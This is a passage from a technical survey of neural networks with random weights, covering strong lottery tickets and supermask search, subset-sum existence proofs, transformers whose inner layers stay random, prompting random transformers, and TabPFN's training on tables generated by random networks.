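| ResNet-50 | Trained | 25 million | 76.1% |

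A subnetwork of the random Wide ResNet-50 matches a trained ResNet-34 while using slightly fewer weights. However, the subnetwork is selected from 69 million weights, and the same architecture is 4.8 points more accurate when its weights are trained. The match depends on using signed constants as the random weights. When the weights are drawn from the usual bell curve, accuracy is more than five points lower, perhaps because many of those weights are close to zero and contribute little.

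When trained, these strong tickets did little better than random subnetworks. Ramanujan and colleagues trained the weights of the Wide ResNet-50 subnetwork with signed constants, and it reached 76.9%, compared with 76.5% for a randomly chosen subnetwork of the same size. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) also notes that edge-popup's subnetworks don't benefit from further training. High accuracy before training therefore doesn't explain why Frankle and Carbin's weak tickets train well.

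### Why a good subnetwork must exist

Ramanujan and colleagues argued informally that a large enough random network probably contains a subnetwork that performs well. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of having weights close to those of a good trained network, the chance that none of S subnetworks does is about (1 − q)^S, which goes to zero as the network grows and S increases. But subnetworks share weights, so they aren't independent draws, and the argument doesn't show how large the network has to be.

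Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They rebuild a given target network by finding a random connection with nearly the right value for each weight. This takes a very wide random network, because a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 lands within 0.001 of a given weight only about once in 1,000 draws. In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) showed that approximating each weight with a sum of several random numbers requires far fewer random numbers.

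Suppose the target weight is 0.400 and the ten random numbers are

0.734, −0.581, 0.297, −0.862, 0.146, −0.405, 0.913, −0.238, 0.069, 0.522.

The closest single number is 0.297, which is off by 0.103. But there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose a subset, and the best of them gives

−0.581 + 0.913 + 0.069 = 0.401.

The error is now 0.001. The same ten numbers can also approximate −0.250 with a different choice:

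0.734 − 0.862 − 0.405 − 0.238 + 0.522 = −0.249.

Each extra random weight doubles the number of subsets, so the error shrinks exponentially and the number of weights needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. It can't grow more slowly, because putting every target between −1 and 1 within ε of some subset's sum takes at least 1/ε subsets, and so at least log₂(1/ε) weights. An error of 0.001 needs at least ten weights by this count, but guaranteeing it for all targets takes more because the sums are unevenly spaced.

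In a network, each of these sums must pass through ReLU units. A path from the input x through a hidden unit contributes v × max(0, ux), where u and v are the random weights before and after the unit. If u is positive, this equals uvx for positive x and zero otherwise. Paths with positive u can therefore handle positive inputs, and paths with negative u can handle negative inputs. The products uv play the role of the ten numbers above. Each layer of the target needs two random layers, so the random network must be twice as deep as the target.

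For the full theorem, take all ReLU networks with l layers of width d in which no layer can lengthen its input. Draw a random network with 2l layers, weights between −1 and 1, and a width of about

C × d × log(d²l / min(ε, δ)),

where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, for *every* one of those target networks there is a mask that brings the random network's output within ε of the target's, for all inputs of length at most 1. Malach and colleagues' proof had required a network wider than the target by a factor of about d⁴l². For a target with 100 units per layer and five layers, that factor is 2.5 billion before constants. In Pensia and colleagues' result it is about log(dl), which is roughly 6.

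These theorems prove that the subnetworks exist, but not that anyone can find them quickly. Malach and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can always find the best subnetwork, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. Pensia and colleagues tried the construction on a trained MNIST network with 397,000 weights, choosing from about 21 random numbers for each weight. The resulting subnetwork kept the original accuracy of 97.19%. The search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores and needed the trained weights as its target.

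Pruning single connections is more powerful than pruning whole units. Malach and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, removing whole units is equivalent to fitting a readout on random features. Yehudai and Shamir showed that random features can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU unit, so pruning whole units has the same weakness. Removing single connections avoids this because it changes the direction a unit responds to, while removing whole units leaves the directions of the remaining units unchanged. For example, a unit with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8 becomes 0.5, 0 and 0.8 when it loses its second connection.

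### Strong tickets in transformers

These proofs did not cover attention, where multiplying a token's query (a list of numbers computed from its embedding) by the other tokens' keys determines how much the token draws on each of them. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to attention in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*.

Pruning one random matrix can't reproduce an arbitrary target matrix, since each entry can only keep its value or become zero. But the attention score of tokens x and y is

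xᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ y / √n,

where n is the length of the queries and keys. The two random matrices W_Q and W_K are multiplied directly, so each entry of the product is a sum of n random terms, and the masks can select among the terms as in the example with ten numbers. The matrices that produce attention's output also come in such a pair. Attention therefore needs extra width but no extra layers. The required width grows with the logarithm of 1/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the text.

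In a small synthetic task with one attention head, the error followed 0.8 × e^(−0.06n), where n is the number of dimensions. Every 12 additional dimensions roughly halve the error, and reaching 0.01 takes about 73 dimensions. The theorem also covers whole transformers, but only those without normalisation layers, which excludes practically all current language models.

The proof requires the query and key weights each to be n^(1/4) times their usual size. When Otsuka and colleagues ran edge-popup on three random GPT-2 models, up to GPT-2 medium in size, with text from Wikipedia, the larger weights tended to lower the loss towards that of trained models. In all three models, the best factor was close to the predicted 2.8. The larger weights probably help because the attention layers of an ordinary untrained transformer average almost evenly over earlier positions. Multiplying both matrices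 by n^(1/4) cancels the division by √n and makes the attention more selective, so different masks can produce more varied behaviour.

### Better ways to find the mask

Edge-popup requires the user to set in advance what share of each layer's weights to keep, and the theory doesn't supply these numbers. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) calculate that even a network with 950 weights in three layers has over 18 million combinations of layer shares. Their method adds a dummy score for every real one, ranks all the scores together and, in its basic form, keeps the top half. The dummy scores don't correspond to any weights, so the number of real connections kept can differ from layer to layer.

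With 5,000 training images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, double-scoring reached 82.7% accuracy and edge-popup 77.7%, but the double-scoring network kept almost twice as many connections. When both methods removed 90.0% of the connections, their accuracies were 78.0% and 77.7%, a difference within the variation between seeds. So most of the apparent gain comes from keeping more connections, and double-scoring's main benefit on this task is probably that it needs less tuning.

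Other recent methods change how they search for masks. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) finds supermasks without sampling. They reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 while keeping a quarter of the weights or fewer. In the same test, a version of Zhou and colleagues' sampling method found no competitive mask once it had to remove more than half the weights. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) also replaces the all-or-nothing choice between keeping and removing a weight with a gradual one during the search.

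A mask can also be found without gradients. In *Beyond Backpropagation* (2026), a program deletes weights by trial and error and keeps a deletion if the loss doesn't rise. One five-layer network had above 95.5% accuracy on the training data with about 1,097 weights left, or 0.33% of the original. However, that run also changed some weights at random, so the accuracy isn't due to the mask alone.

The same score-and-select method also works on trained networks. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it to adapt models that process both images and text. The fixed weights in these models already contain much information from earlier training, so the paper's results are weak evidence about random weights.

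### How much information a mask can hold

Ramanujan and colleagues used data to choose the mask, which can hold a lot of information, even though they describe their results as "untrained subnetworks".

The mask for Zhou and colleagues' MNIST network has one bit per connection, so it can store up to about 266,000 bits. The labels of the 55,000 training images require 55,000 × log₂ 10, or about 183,000 bits. The mask could therefore, in principle, store every training label.

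If a mask keeps a fixed share p of the connections, each choice holds a little less than one bit on average:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.3 this is 0.88 bits per weight. The mask for the Wide ResNet-50, which has 69 million weights, therefore holds up to about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. The labels of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images come to about 13 million bits.

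These figures are upper limits, and a search can take much less information from the data. If one mask in every 2ᵏ works equally well, finding one takes only about k bits of selection, because it doesn't matter which of the good masks is found. The same count applies to drawing whole weight settings at random until one fits.

Christopherson and colleagues compared several methods of choosing which connections to keep, giving each the same random starting weights. With 90% of the connections removed, a random mask scored 8.9%, slightly below chance, and edge-popup's mask scored 77.7%. Both masks kept the same number of connections from the same network, so the difference must come from which connections they kept. The researchers also tested movement pruning, which learns a mask and the weights together. When they applied its mask to the original random weights, the network still scored 76.3%.

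According to the theorem, one random network contains approximations of all target networks of a given size, including networks that recognise digits and networks that get every digit wrong. Its weights are no more suited to the useful networks than to the useless ones, just as the ten numbers in the example were no more suited to 0.400 than to −0.250. The information about which subnetwork to keep therefore has to come from the search.

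Masks are also a compact way to store a network because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a seed and a mask are enough to reconstruct it. The Wide ResNet-50 subnetwork takes up 7.6 megabytes plus the seed, compared with about 87 megabytes for the matching ResNet-34 at 32 bits per weight. *LotteryCodec* (2025) applies the idea to image compression by searching a random network for a subnetwork that represents the image.

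### Searching for the wiring instead

A supermask fits one particular draw of the weights, so a new seed requires a new mask. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) wanted wiring that works for many weight values. All connections in each of their networks share a single weight value.

The search starts with a population of networks that have no hidden units and only some of the possible connections. A program runs each network with the shared weight set to −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and averages the scores. It ranks the networks by score and simplicity, then makes changed copies of the best ones. A change can insert a unit, add a connection or give a unit a different activation function, such as a sine or a step. The program then repeats the cycle with the new population.

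On MNIST, the final network had 1,849 connections. With a randomly chosen shared weight, its accuracy averaged 82.0%, with a spread of 18.7 points. Combining the votes of copies with different shared weights raised accuracy to 91.6%, and picking the best shared weight gave 91.9%. Training every weight separately raised it to 94.2%. A linear classifier with trained weights also gets 91.6%, and Gaier and Ha cite 99.3% for a small trained convolutional network.

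The name "weight agnostic" is an overstatement, because these networks fail when each connection gets its own random weight, as in ordinary random initialisation. On a task that involves swinging up a pole and balancing it on a moving cart, the best wiring earned an average reward of 515 when all connections shared one random weight and 57 when they had separate random weights. Training the separate weights raised the reward to 932. Gaier and Ha explain that the size of the weights matters little, but their signs have to be consistent. They had first tried to evolve wiring for separate random weights. At one point this appeared to work, but a bug had given every connection the same random value.

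The MNIST score is well above chance with untrained weights, but the wiring was selected using the training images. The search tested about 3.9 million candidates (4,096 generations of 960 networks) on batches of 1,000 labelled digits.

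## Transformers whose inner layers stay random

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only a transformer's input embeddings and its unembedding, the weights that produce the logits. They left every layer in between at its random starting values. Unlike masking, which removes some of the randomly weighted connections, this method keeps them all and changes only how data enter and leave the network.

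### Four tasks with trained ends

The models followed the GPT-2 design, with two layers of width 1,024 and 25.2 million random inner weights. Training adjusted the token embeddings, the position embeddings (which mark where in the sequence a token stands) and the unembedding. Together these contained 90,000 to 627,000 numbers, depending on the task.

In modular addition, the model gets two numbers from 0 to 198 and must give the remainder of their sum after division by 199. Zhong and Andreas kept 5% of the 39,601 possible pairs for testing. In the needle-in-a-haystack task, the model reads up to 30 pairs of markers and values, such as "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4", then one of the markers again, and must give that marker's value. For b, the answer is 2. Decimal addition uses two ten-digit numbers, written backwards so that carries run in the same direction as the text. In the last task, the model must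 decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The table gives the median accuracy over ten random starts. The LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers.

| Task | Random inner layers | Fully trained transformer | Fully trained LSTM | Random inner layers, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.3% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 7.5% |
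| Decimal addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.0% | 26.6% |
| Parentheses | 100.0% | 92.3% | 100.0% | 87.3% |

The wide transformer with random inner layers solved all four tasks consistently across the ten starts. Full training scored 92.3% on parentheses, probably because the training settings were poorly chosen, as Zhong and Andreas point out. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM comes almost entirely from decimal addition. Zhong and Andreas take this advantage as a sign that the transformer architecture suits this kind of training, but testing that directly would require a comparison with an LSTM whose inner weights are also random.

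The parentheses task is also rather easy. A transformer with a plain running sum in place of attention scored 97.3% on it, but only 17.7% on the haystack task and 26.4% on decimal addition. Success on the latter two tasks is therefore better evidence that the random attention layers do something useful.

Zhong and Andreas then trained only some of the outer parts:

| Trained parts | Modular addition, new pairs | Haystack | Decimal addition | Parentheses |
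|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | 0.4% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% |
| Token and position embeddings | 1.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Token embeddings and unembedding | 100.0% | 98.5% | 48.5% | 100.0% |

Training only the unembedding is equivalent to fitting a readout on random features, and it fails. In modular addition, the model got 47.9% of the training pairs right but did no better than guessing on new ones, so it had only memorised training pairs. In the haystack task, picking one of the listed values at random would already be right about 13% of the time.

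Zhong and Andreas conclude, correctly, that both ends must be trained for a model to do all the tasks reliably. But the input end matters much more, since training the embeddings alone was enough for three of the four tasks. Modular addition may be the exception because it has 199 possible answers, and the answer usually isn't among the input tokens. In the haystack task the model only has to copy a token, and the other two tasks have few possible outputs at each step.

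### How embeddings can use random layers

Trained embeddings can make a random attention head useful. The head's attention score between a query token with embedding q and another token with embedding k is qᵀMk, where M combines the random query and key matrices. Training can't change M, but it can make the query attend to a token k₁ by moving the query's embedding to q = Mk₁. The score with k₁ is then |Mk₁|², which is positive, while the score with an unrelated token k₂ is (Mk₁)·(Mk₂), which is close to zero on average. Almost any random matrix can pick out matching pairs in this way, given suitable embeddings.

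This is an idealised case, but Zhong and Andreas found a similar pattern in their haystack model. A head in the first layer made each value attend to the marker before it, and a head in the second layer then made the final marker attend to the right value. Fully trained language models develop much the same two-step circuit, known as an induction head.

For modular addition, training arranged the embeddings of the numbers in circles. Angles on a circle wrap round at 360°, just as modular addition wraps round at the modulus. If 199 numbers are evenly spaced, 150 lies at about 271° and 100 at about 181°. These add up to about 452°, which is equivalent to 92°, the position of 51, the correct answer to 150 + 100 modulo 199. The random layers still have to combine the two numbers, but the task-specific circular arrangement comes from training.

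Zhong and Andreas call their general explanation subspace selection. A random network computes different things in different parts of the 1,024-dimensional space that its tokens occupy. Training the input and output layers finds a low-dimensional subspace where the random layers already compute something usable, and encodes the inputs in it. In modular addition, the ten directions with the most variance accounted for 72.9% of the variance in the embeddings and 44.7% after the second layer. The ten most variable single units accounted for only about 3%, so the computation isn't confined to a small subnetwork.

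Fully trained transformers can also work in few dimensions. In the haystack task, ten directions held 83.5% of the variance after the first layer of the fully trained model and 30.0% in the random one. For a more direct test, Zhong and Andreas chose a computation that needs many dimensions. They trained the input and output layers of a random transformer to copy the output of other, smaller transformers. The error rose sharply as the width of the copied model increased from 12 to 16 to 32, which their explanation predicts.

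Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, instead explain the small subspaces by rank collapse, in which random layers make the tokens of a sequence more and more alike. They found that a transformer with trained ends scored 100% on decimal addition with two layers, 23.5% with eight and 22.9% with 16. Collapse probably explains this decline with depth, but it can't fully explain the subspaces, because in modular addition the embeddings were already concentrated before any random layer had acted on them.

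### Memorisation and language

A model can solve arithmetic by learning a rule. To test memorisation alone, Zhong and Andreas assigned a random number from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers, so each answer takes log₂ 512 = 9 bits to store. Both models had two layers of width 128.

| | Fully trained | Random inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers memorised | 80.54% | 4.53% |
| Bits stored | 1,900,177 | 106,876 |
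| Trained parameters | 659,584 | 262,784 |
| Bits per trained parameter | 2.88 | 0.41 |

The random model had 40% as many trained parameters but stored less than 6% as much. Since the answers are arbitrary, the random layers can't contain them in advance, so all the stored associations must be in the embeddings and unembedding. These store such associations inefficiently when the layers between them stay fixed.

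Language modelling needs both rules and memory. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a random transformer of width 512 with about 10 million trained parameters reached a loss of 2.64. A fully trained model of width 32 did about as well with 0.7 million trained parameters, and larger fully trained models reached 1.35. A model with a loss of 2.64 typically gives the right token a probability of 7%, compared with 26% at a loss of 1.35. Random models with two layers did better than those with four.

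The random model's stories are mostly grammatical and stay on the subject. Given the start of a story about a boy who builds a tower of blocks, it continued with "Max's tower fell down and landed on his floor", but the story soon became incoherent. The model's loss of 2.64 is far below the 9.21 of a uniform guess over the vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. Part of that improvement needs no inner layers, because an embedding joined directly to an unembedding can learn which token tends to follow which.

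### The embedding as a program

*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) proves that a wide enough random transformer can exactly imitate every smaller transformer with the same numbers of layers and heads. Only the input embedding has to change, and it acts as a program that describes the model to imitate. The basic theorem covers attention-only transformers and holds with probability 1 over the random draw.

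The proof splits the computation into paths. With H heads in each of L layers, information can take H^L routes through the model, one for each choice of a head in every layer. The embedding needs room for the weights along each route. For two or more heads, a sufficient width is

2dH(H^L − 1)/(H − 1) + H^L d_in,

where d is the size of each head and d_in is the number of input dimensions. A model with two layers, four heads of size 24 and four possible tokens needs a width of 1,024. But the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes about 9 trillion routes. Liu and colleagues also prove that any construction that reproduces the other model's attention patterns needs a width of at least H^(L/2). For 12 layers and 12 heads that is about 3 million, while the smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768.

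Zhong and Andreas write that some algorithmic abilities are present in transformers before training. Under this theorem, that is true only in a weak sense, because useless functions are present too, as they are with masks on random weights. Here the embedding has to select the useful function.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the right embedding. Liu and colleagues trained embeddings and unembeddings for a task in which the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it, and repeats this a set number of times. With two repetitions, a random attention-only model scored 30.5%, compared with 20% for guessing. Adding residual connections and layer normalisation raised this to 85.7%. The theorem extends to residual connections but not to standard layer normalisation, which helped most in practice.

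### Prompting a random transformer

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, leave even the embedding and the output layer random. They control the model only through a soft prompt, a series of vectors placed before the input. These vectors can contain any numbers and need not correspond to words.

Their prompt makes the model carry out kernel regression. Given examples x₁, …, xₙ with answers y₁, …, yₙ, the prediction for a new input x is a weighted average of the answers,

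(w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), with wᵢ = e^(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²).

These weights are values of the Gaussian kernel, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly they fall with distance. Suppose the answer is 1 at x₁ = 0 and 3 at x₂ = 1, and h is 0.5. For a new input of 0.25, the weights are 0.88 and 0.32, and the prediction is about 1.54.

Softmax attention also computes a weighted average, with weights proportional to e raised to the attention scores. To match the two, write out the exponent:

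−|x − xᵢ|²/2h² = −|x|²/2h² + x·xᵢ/h² − |xᵢ|²/2h².

The first term on the right is the same for every example, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. The rest is linear in x, and so is the attention score between the new input and a fixed prompt vector. In the small example, the scores should be 0 and −1. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which again give 1.54.

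Each example gets one prompt vector. If the inputs have three coordinates, this vector must satisfy five linear equations: three to match the part of the score that depends on x, one to match the constant part, and one to make the vector contribute the answer yᵢ to the output. In a model of width 256, the vector has 256 unknown entries. With random Gaussian weights, a solution exists with probability 1, and a standard formula gives the smallest one.

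One unwanted term remains because the new input also attends to itself. Hsu and Lai add a constant β to all the prompt's scores, which multiplies the prompt's weights by e^β and makes the extra term negligible.

### What the theorem covers

The model in the theorem has one attention layer with one head, between a random linear embedding and a random linear output layer, each with a bias. It has no feed-forward layers, residual connections or normalisation. The function f to be learned must satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′|^α for some constant L and some α between 0 and 1, so it can't change too abruptly. Examples and new inputs are drawn uniformly from a smooth, bounded surface of dimension d, and the answers may contain bounded noise that averages to zero.

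Under these conditions, for almost every draw of the weights, n examples can be turned into a prompt of n vectors whose average squared error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2α/(2α + d)),

apart from logarithmic factors. The same prompt works for all new inputs. No method can achieve a better rate from noisy examples in general, again apart from logarithmic factors. In tests on the surface of a sphere, with ten seeds, the constructed prompts were practically indistinguishable from ordinary kernel regression.

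The information about the task is in the prompt, where each vector encodes one example and its answer. The softmax, which is part of the architecture, does the weighting and averaging. The random weights only scramble the numbers, and the construction solves for prompt vectors that undo the scrambling. "Training-free" here means without gradient descent. Computing the prompt still requires labelled examples and full access to the weights.

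Hsu and Lai say their result shows, "in an approximation-theoretic sense", that pretraining is optional. The qualification matters because the theorem is not evidence that a random model could follow a written instruction. Doing that requires knowledge of words, which a random model hasn't learned.

The required prompt length is also a practical problem. On a two-dimensional surface with α = 1, halving the error takes four times as many vectors, and in ten dimensions it takes 64 times as many. Hsu and Lai leave open the minimum number of vectors needed. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the number of separate input-output pairs a transformer can memorise through a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. This doesn't settle the question, because a smooth function might need fewer vectors than arbitrary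 pairs do.

Meyer and colleagues also prove that a given transformer can memorise only a limited amount this way, however long the prompt is. Their result assumes a limit on the size of the numbers in the prompt, so it doesn't contradict an error that keeps shrinking as n grows. In Hsu and Lai's construction, the guaranteed bound on the size of the prompt's numbers grows with n, roughly as √n on the sphere. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so this growth would eventually become a problem.

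Finding such prompts by gradient descent can also fail. In the fully random model, training the prompts produced nothing meaningful, probably because the large random weights made the attention scores too extreme. When the embedding and output layer had a simple fixed form and only the attention weights were random, trained prompts worked slightly better than the constructed ones. Hsu and Lai leave open whether their method extends to deeper models with the usual feed-forward layers and normalisation.

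### Freezing only attention or only the feed-forward layers

Dong and colleagues tested what each part of a transformer contributes by training versions of a LLaMA-style model in which just one component stayed random. They froze the feed-forward layers in one version and the query and key weights, which determine where attention goes, in another. In a third, called MixiT, they fixed the attention proportions themselves at random values, so every input was mixed in the same way.

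| Task | All trained | Random feed-forward layers | Random queries and keys | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated look-up | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Memorising random pairs | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | – | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Wikipedia text (loss) | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
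| Educational web text (loss) | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Freezing the feed-forward layers mainly reduced how much the model could memorise, and hardly affected its ability to look things up in the input. Freezing also halved the number of trained parameters, but that only partly explains the loss of memory, because storage per trained parameter also fell, from 2.98 bits to 1.13.

Keeping the query and key matrices random reduces performance surprisingly little. The attention scores still depend on the input, and the trained embeddings and other layers can adapt to the random matrices, as in the example of a single head. Those trained parts must then store whatever the model learns about which tokens to attend to. Dong and colleagues call the result competitive on language modelling. That is fair for the web text, where the typical probability of the right token is about 10% lower than with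 full training, but generous for Wikipedia, where it is about 25% lower. Training was also 24% faster with the random matrices.

With fixed mixing, the haystack score falls to about what picking a listed value at random would give. The position of the right value changes with each input, but the model can't change which positions it draws on. Fixed mixing is good enough for judging whether a review is positive, presumably because the answer depends mostly on which words appear, not where they appear.

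In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) froze all the attention weights, including those that determine what attention passes on. They trained the rest of the model from scratch on the labels of five tasks from the Long-Range Arena, a benchmark of classification problems with long inputs. Accuracy didn't change on three tasks, and it rose from 50.3% to 53.5% on CIFAR-10 images, fed in as a row of pixels. On Pathfinder, where the model must judge whether a line connects two points, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 50%, which is chance. Freezing the feed-forward layers as well lowered the scores on CIFAR-10 and two of the other tasks.

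Coser and colleagues show that random attention matched trained attention on these tasks only because the trained version performed poorly. They first trained the same models to fill in hidden parts of the same inputs, without labels, and then trained them on the labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 72%, so attention could learn something useful there that training from scratch on labels had failed to find.

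They also tested which weights carried the benefit by keeping only some from this first stage and randomising the rest again before training on labels. On CIFAR-10, keeping the attention, embedding and normalisation weights gave 71.4%, almost the full benefit. Keeping the feed-forward weights instead of the attention weights gave 49.5%, no better than starting from scratch.

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six random layers with a six-layer slice of Gemma 4 31B, a trained language model from Google, keeping both frozen. The random layers did worse on copying and addition. On a third task, their training loss stayed near 0.693, the value for guessing between two answers, through 50,000 steps. Depth may be part of the reason, since Dong and colleagues found that random transformers with trained ends get worse as layers are added.

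*Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) reports the reverse experiment, which froze the token embeddings as images of random black and white pixels and trained the inner layers. The model still learned, though 5 to 10 times more slowly. Its embeddings only distinguished one token from another, so later layers had to store whatever the model learned about the tokens' meaning.

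## Random networks as sources of training data

A random network can also generate training data for another network, usually a transformer. The random network itself is never trained, and it has no role once the data exist. Training changes all of the second network's weights, so that network's good performance is not evidence that random weights could do the task.

The most successful example is TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. A typical table has a row for each patient, columns for test results, and a last column for the diagnosis, which is missing for some patients. For about 20 years, the best methods for such problems were ensembles of decision trees, fitted separately to each table. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann, Müller and colleagues instead trained one transformer on about 130 million artificial tables.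 It can handle a new table without further training.

### Making one artificial table

The program first randomly chooses the table's size and difficulty, and then a causal graph, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. To make a row, it puts random noise into the nodes that have no causes and passes it along the arrows. Some arrows apply a small one-layer network, with weights drawn by Glorot and Bengio's rule and an activation function picked at random from a list that includes tanh, sine and squaring. Others apply a random decision tree, or turn numbers into categories by finding the nearest of several random points. Each arrow also adds a little noise.

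In TabPFN's generator every node holds a list of numbers, but one number per node is enough to show the idea. Suppose z is random noise with two effects:

a = tanh(0.5z + 0.1) + noise

b = (0.9z + 0.3)² + noise

A category t is 0 if b is closer to 0.4, and 1 if b is closer to 1.8. Another node, d, is not connected to the rest.

| z | a | b | d | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 1.31 | 0 |
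| −1.0 | −0.40 | 0.37 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 2.77 | 0.48 | 1 |
| −2.2 | −0.74 | 2.80 | 0.90 | 1 |

The program now picks some nodes at random as columns and discards the rest. Suppose it keeps a and d as features and t as the target. Then t is 1 when a is far from zero in either direction, a rule that a linear classifier would miss. Column d does not help predict t, and real tables often contain such columns. Finally, the program may distort a column's scale, group its values into bins or delete some cells, so that the transformer also learns to cope with these problems.

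### What the transformer learns from the tables

In each table, the program hides the target in 128 rows, and the transformer has to predict it from up to 2,048 labelled rows. Every table comes from a new graph, so memorising old tables doesn't help. The transformer has to work out from the labelled rows how the target depends on the features.

Let φ stand for one complete generator and D for the labelled rows. The best possible prediction for a new row x averages over all generators, weighted by how probable each one is given D:

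p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ.

Suppose there are only two generators, and the labelled rows make the first three times as probable as the second. If the first gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.2, the best prediction is the weighted average, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. For a realistic range of generators, this average becomes an integral, which *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on similar models, notes is intractable. However, drawing tables from the generators is easy, and the average loss on them is lowest when the transformer's output equals the integral, so training on these tables teaches the transformer to approximate it.

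The model's weights stay fixed when it makes predictions on a real table. It takes the labelled and unlabelled rows together as input and predicts the missing labels in a single pass.

The transformer receives only the tables, not the graphs used to generate them. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) nevertheless used a trained decoder to extract information about cause and effect from the transformer's middle layers.

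### Three seconds against four hours

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 real classification datasets with at most 10,000 rows, 500 features and 10 classes. CatBoost is a leading tree-based method, and AutoGluon automatically tunes and combines many models.

| Method | Time per dataset | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, default settings | 2.8 seconds on average | 0.939 |
| AutoGluon | up to 4 hours | 0.914 |
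| CatBoost, tuned | up to 4 hours | 0.822 |
| CatBoost, default settings | – | 0.752 |

The scores measure how well each method ranks cases by class. They are rescaled so that the best method on a dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so a lead of 0.025 is not 2.5 points of accuracy. The 2.8 seconds exclude TabPFN's training, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards but only has to happen once. TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the other methods on ordinary processors, though a graphics card did not improve the other methods' results.

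TabPFN's speed advantage applies only to fitting. With 10,000 labelled rows and ten columns, it needed 0.2 seconds for one new prediction, while CatBoost needed 0.0002 seconds. When the target was a number instead of a class, TabPFN with default settings still beat tuned CatBoost, but the win over AutoGluon came from a tuned ensemble of TabPFN models, which took five minutes.

TabPFN's weights are trained only on artificial data, but Hollmann and colleagues chose the settings of the generator that produces this data by checking performance on a separate collection of real datasets. The generator therefore contains some information about real tables, much as an architecture found by search can contain information about a task.

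### When real tables look different

*Seldon TFM family* states the main condition for success, which is that the real table has to resemble those from the generator. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a mismatch can make predictions less accurate and their probabilities less reliable. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), further training on real tables improved the results, so the artificial ones had left something out. (Prior Labs is a company founded by two of TabPFN's authors and a partner. SAP is buying it, according to the University of Freiburg's *From a Nature paper to a billion-dollar investment by SAP*.)

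The first TabPFN, from 2023, handled 1,000 rows and 100 features. The version in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) handles a million rows and 6,000 features, and its best variant ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark. On a broader benchmark, TabPFN-3.5 came first overall, but tuned ensembles of ordinary layered networks did better on very large tables and on tables where the new rows came from a later period or a different group, such as another hospital. On tables of the second kind with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these ensembles. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports similar performance in medicine.

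It is hard to tell how much the random networks contribute to these results. The original generator mixed causal models with randomly drawn neural networks. The second version had a richer set of functions but also changed the transformer, so *Shaping the Prior* (2026) concludes that its gains cannot be attributed to the generator alone. The same is true of version 3.5, which added new kinds of artificial tables and doubled the transformer's width.

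### Turning noise into text

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, used random networks to generate sequences. A string of independent random characters contains nothing a model could learn to predict. Passing the string through a randomly initialised LSTM can't add information, but it does add structure, because some characters and combinations recur in the output.

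Bloem randomly initialised new LSTMs throughout training and used them to produce about 20 million sequences of 512 characters, or roughly 10 billion characters. Their outputs went back into a pool that supplied input to later LSTMs, so some sequences had passed through several random networks. This recycling improved the results.

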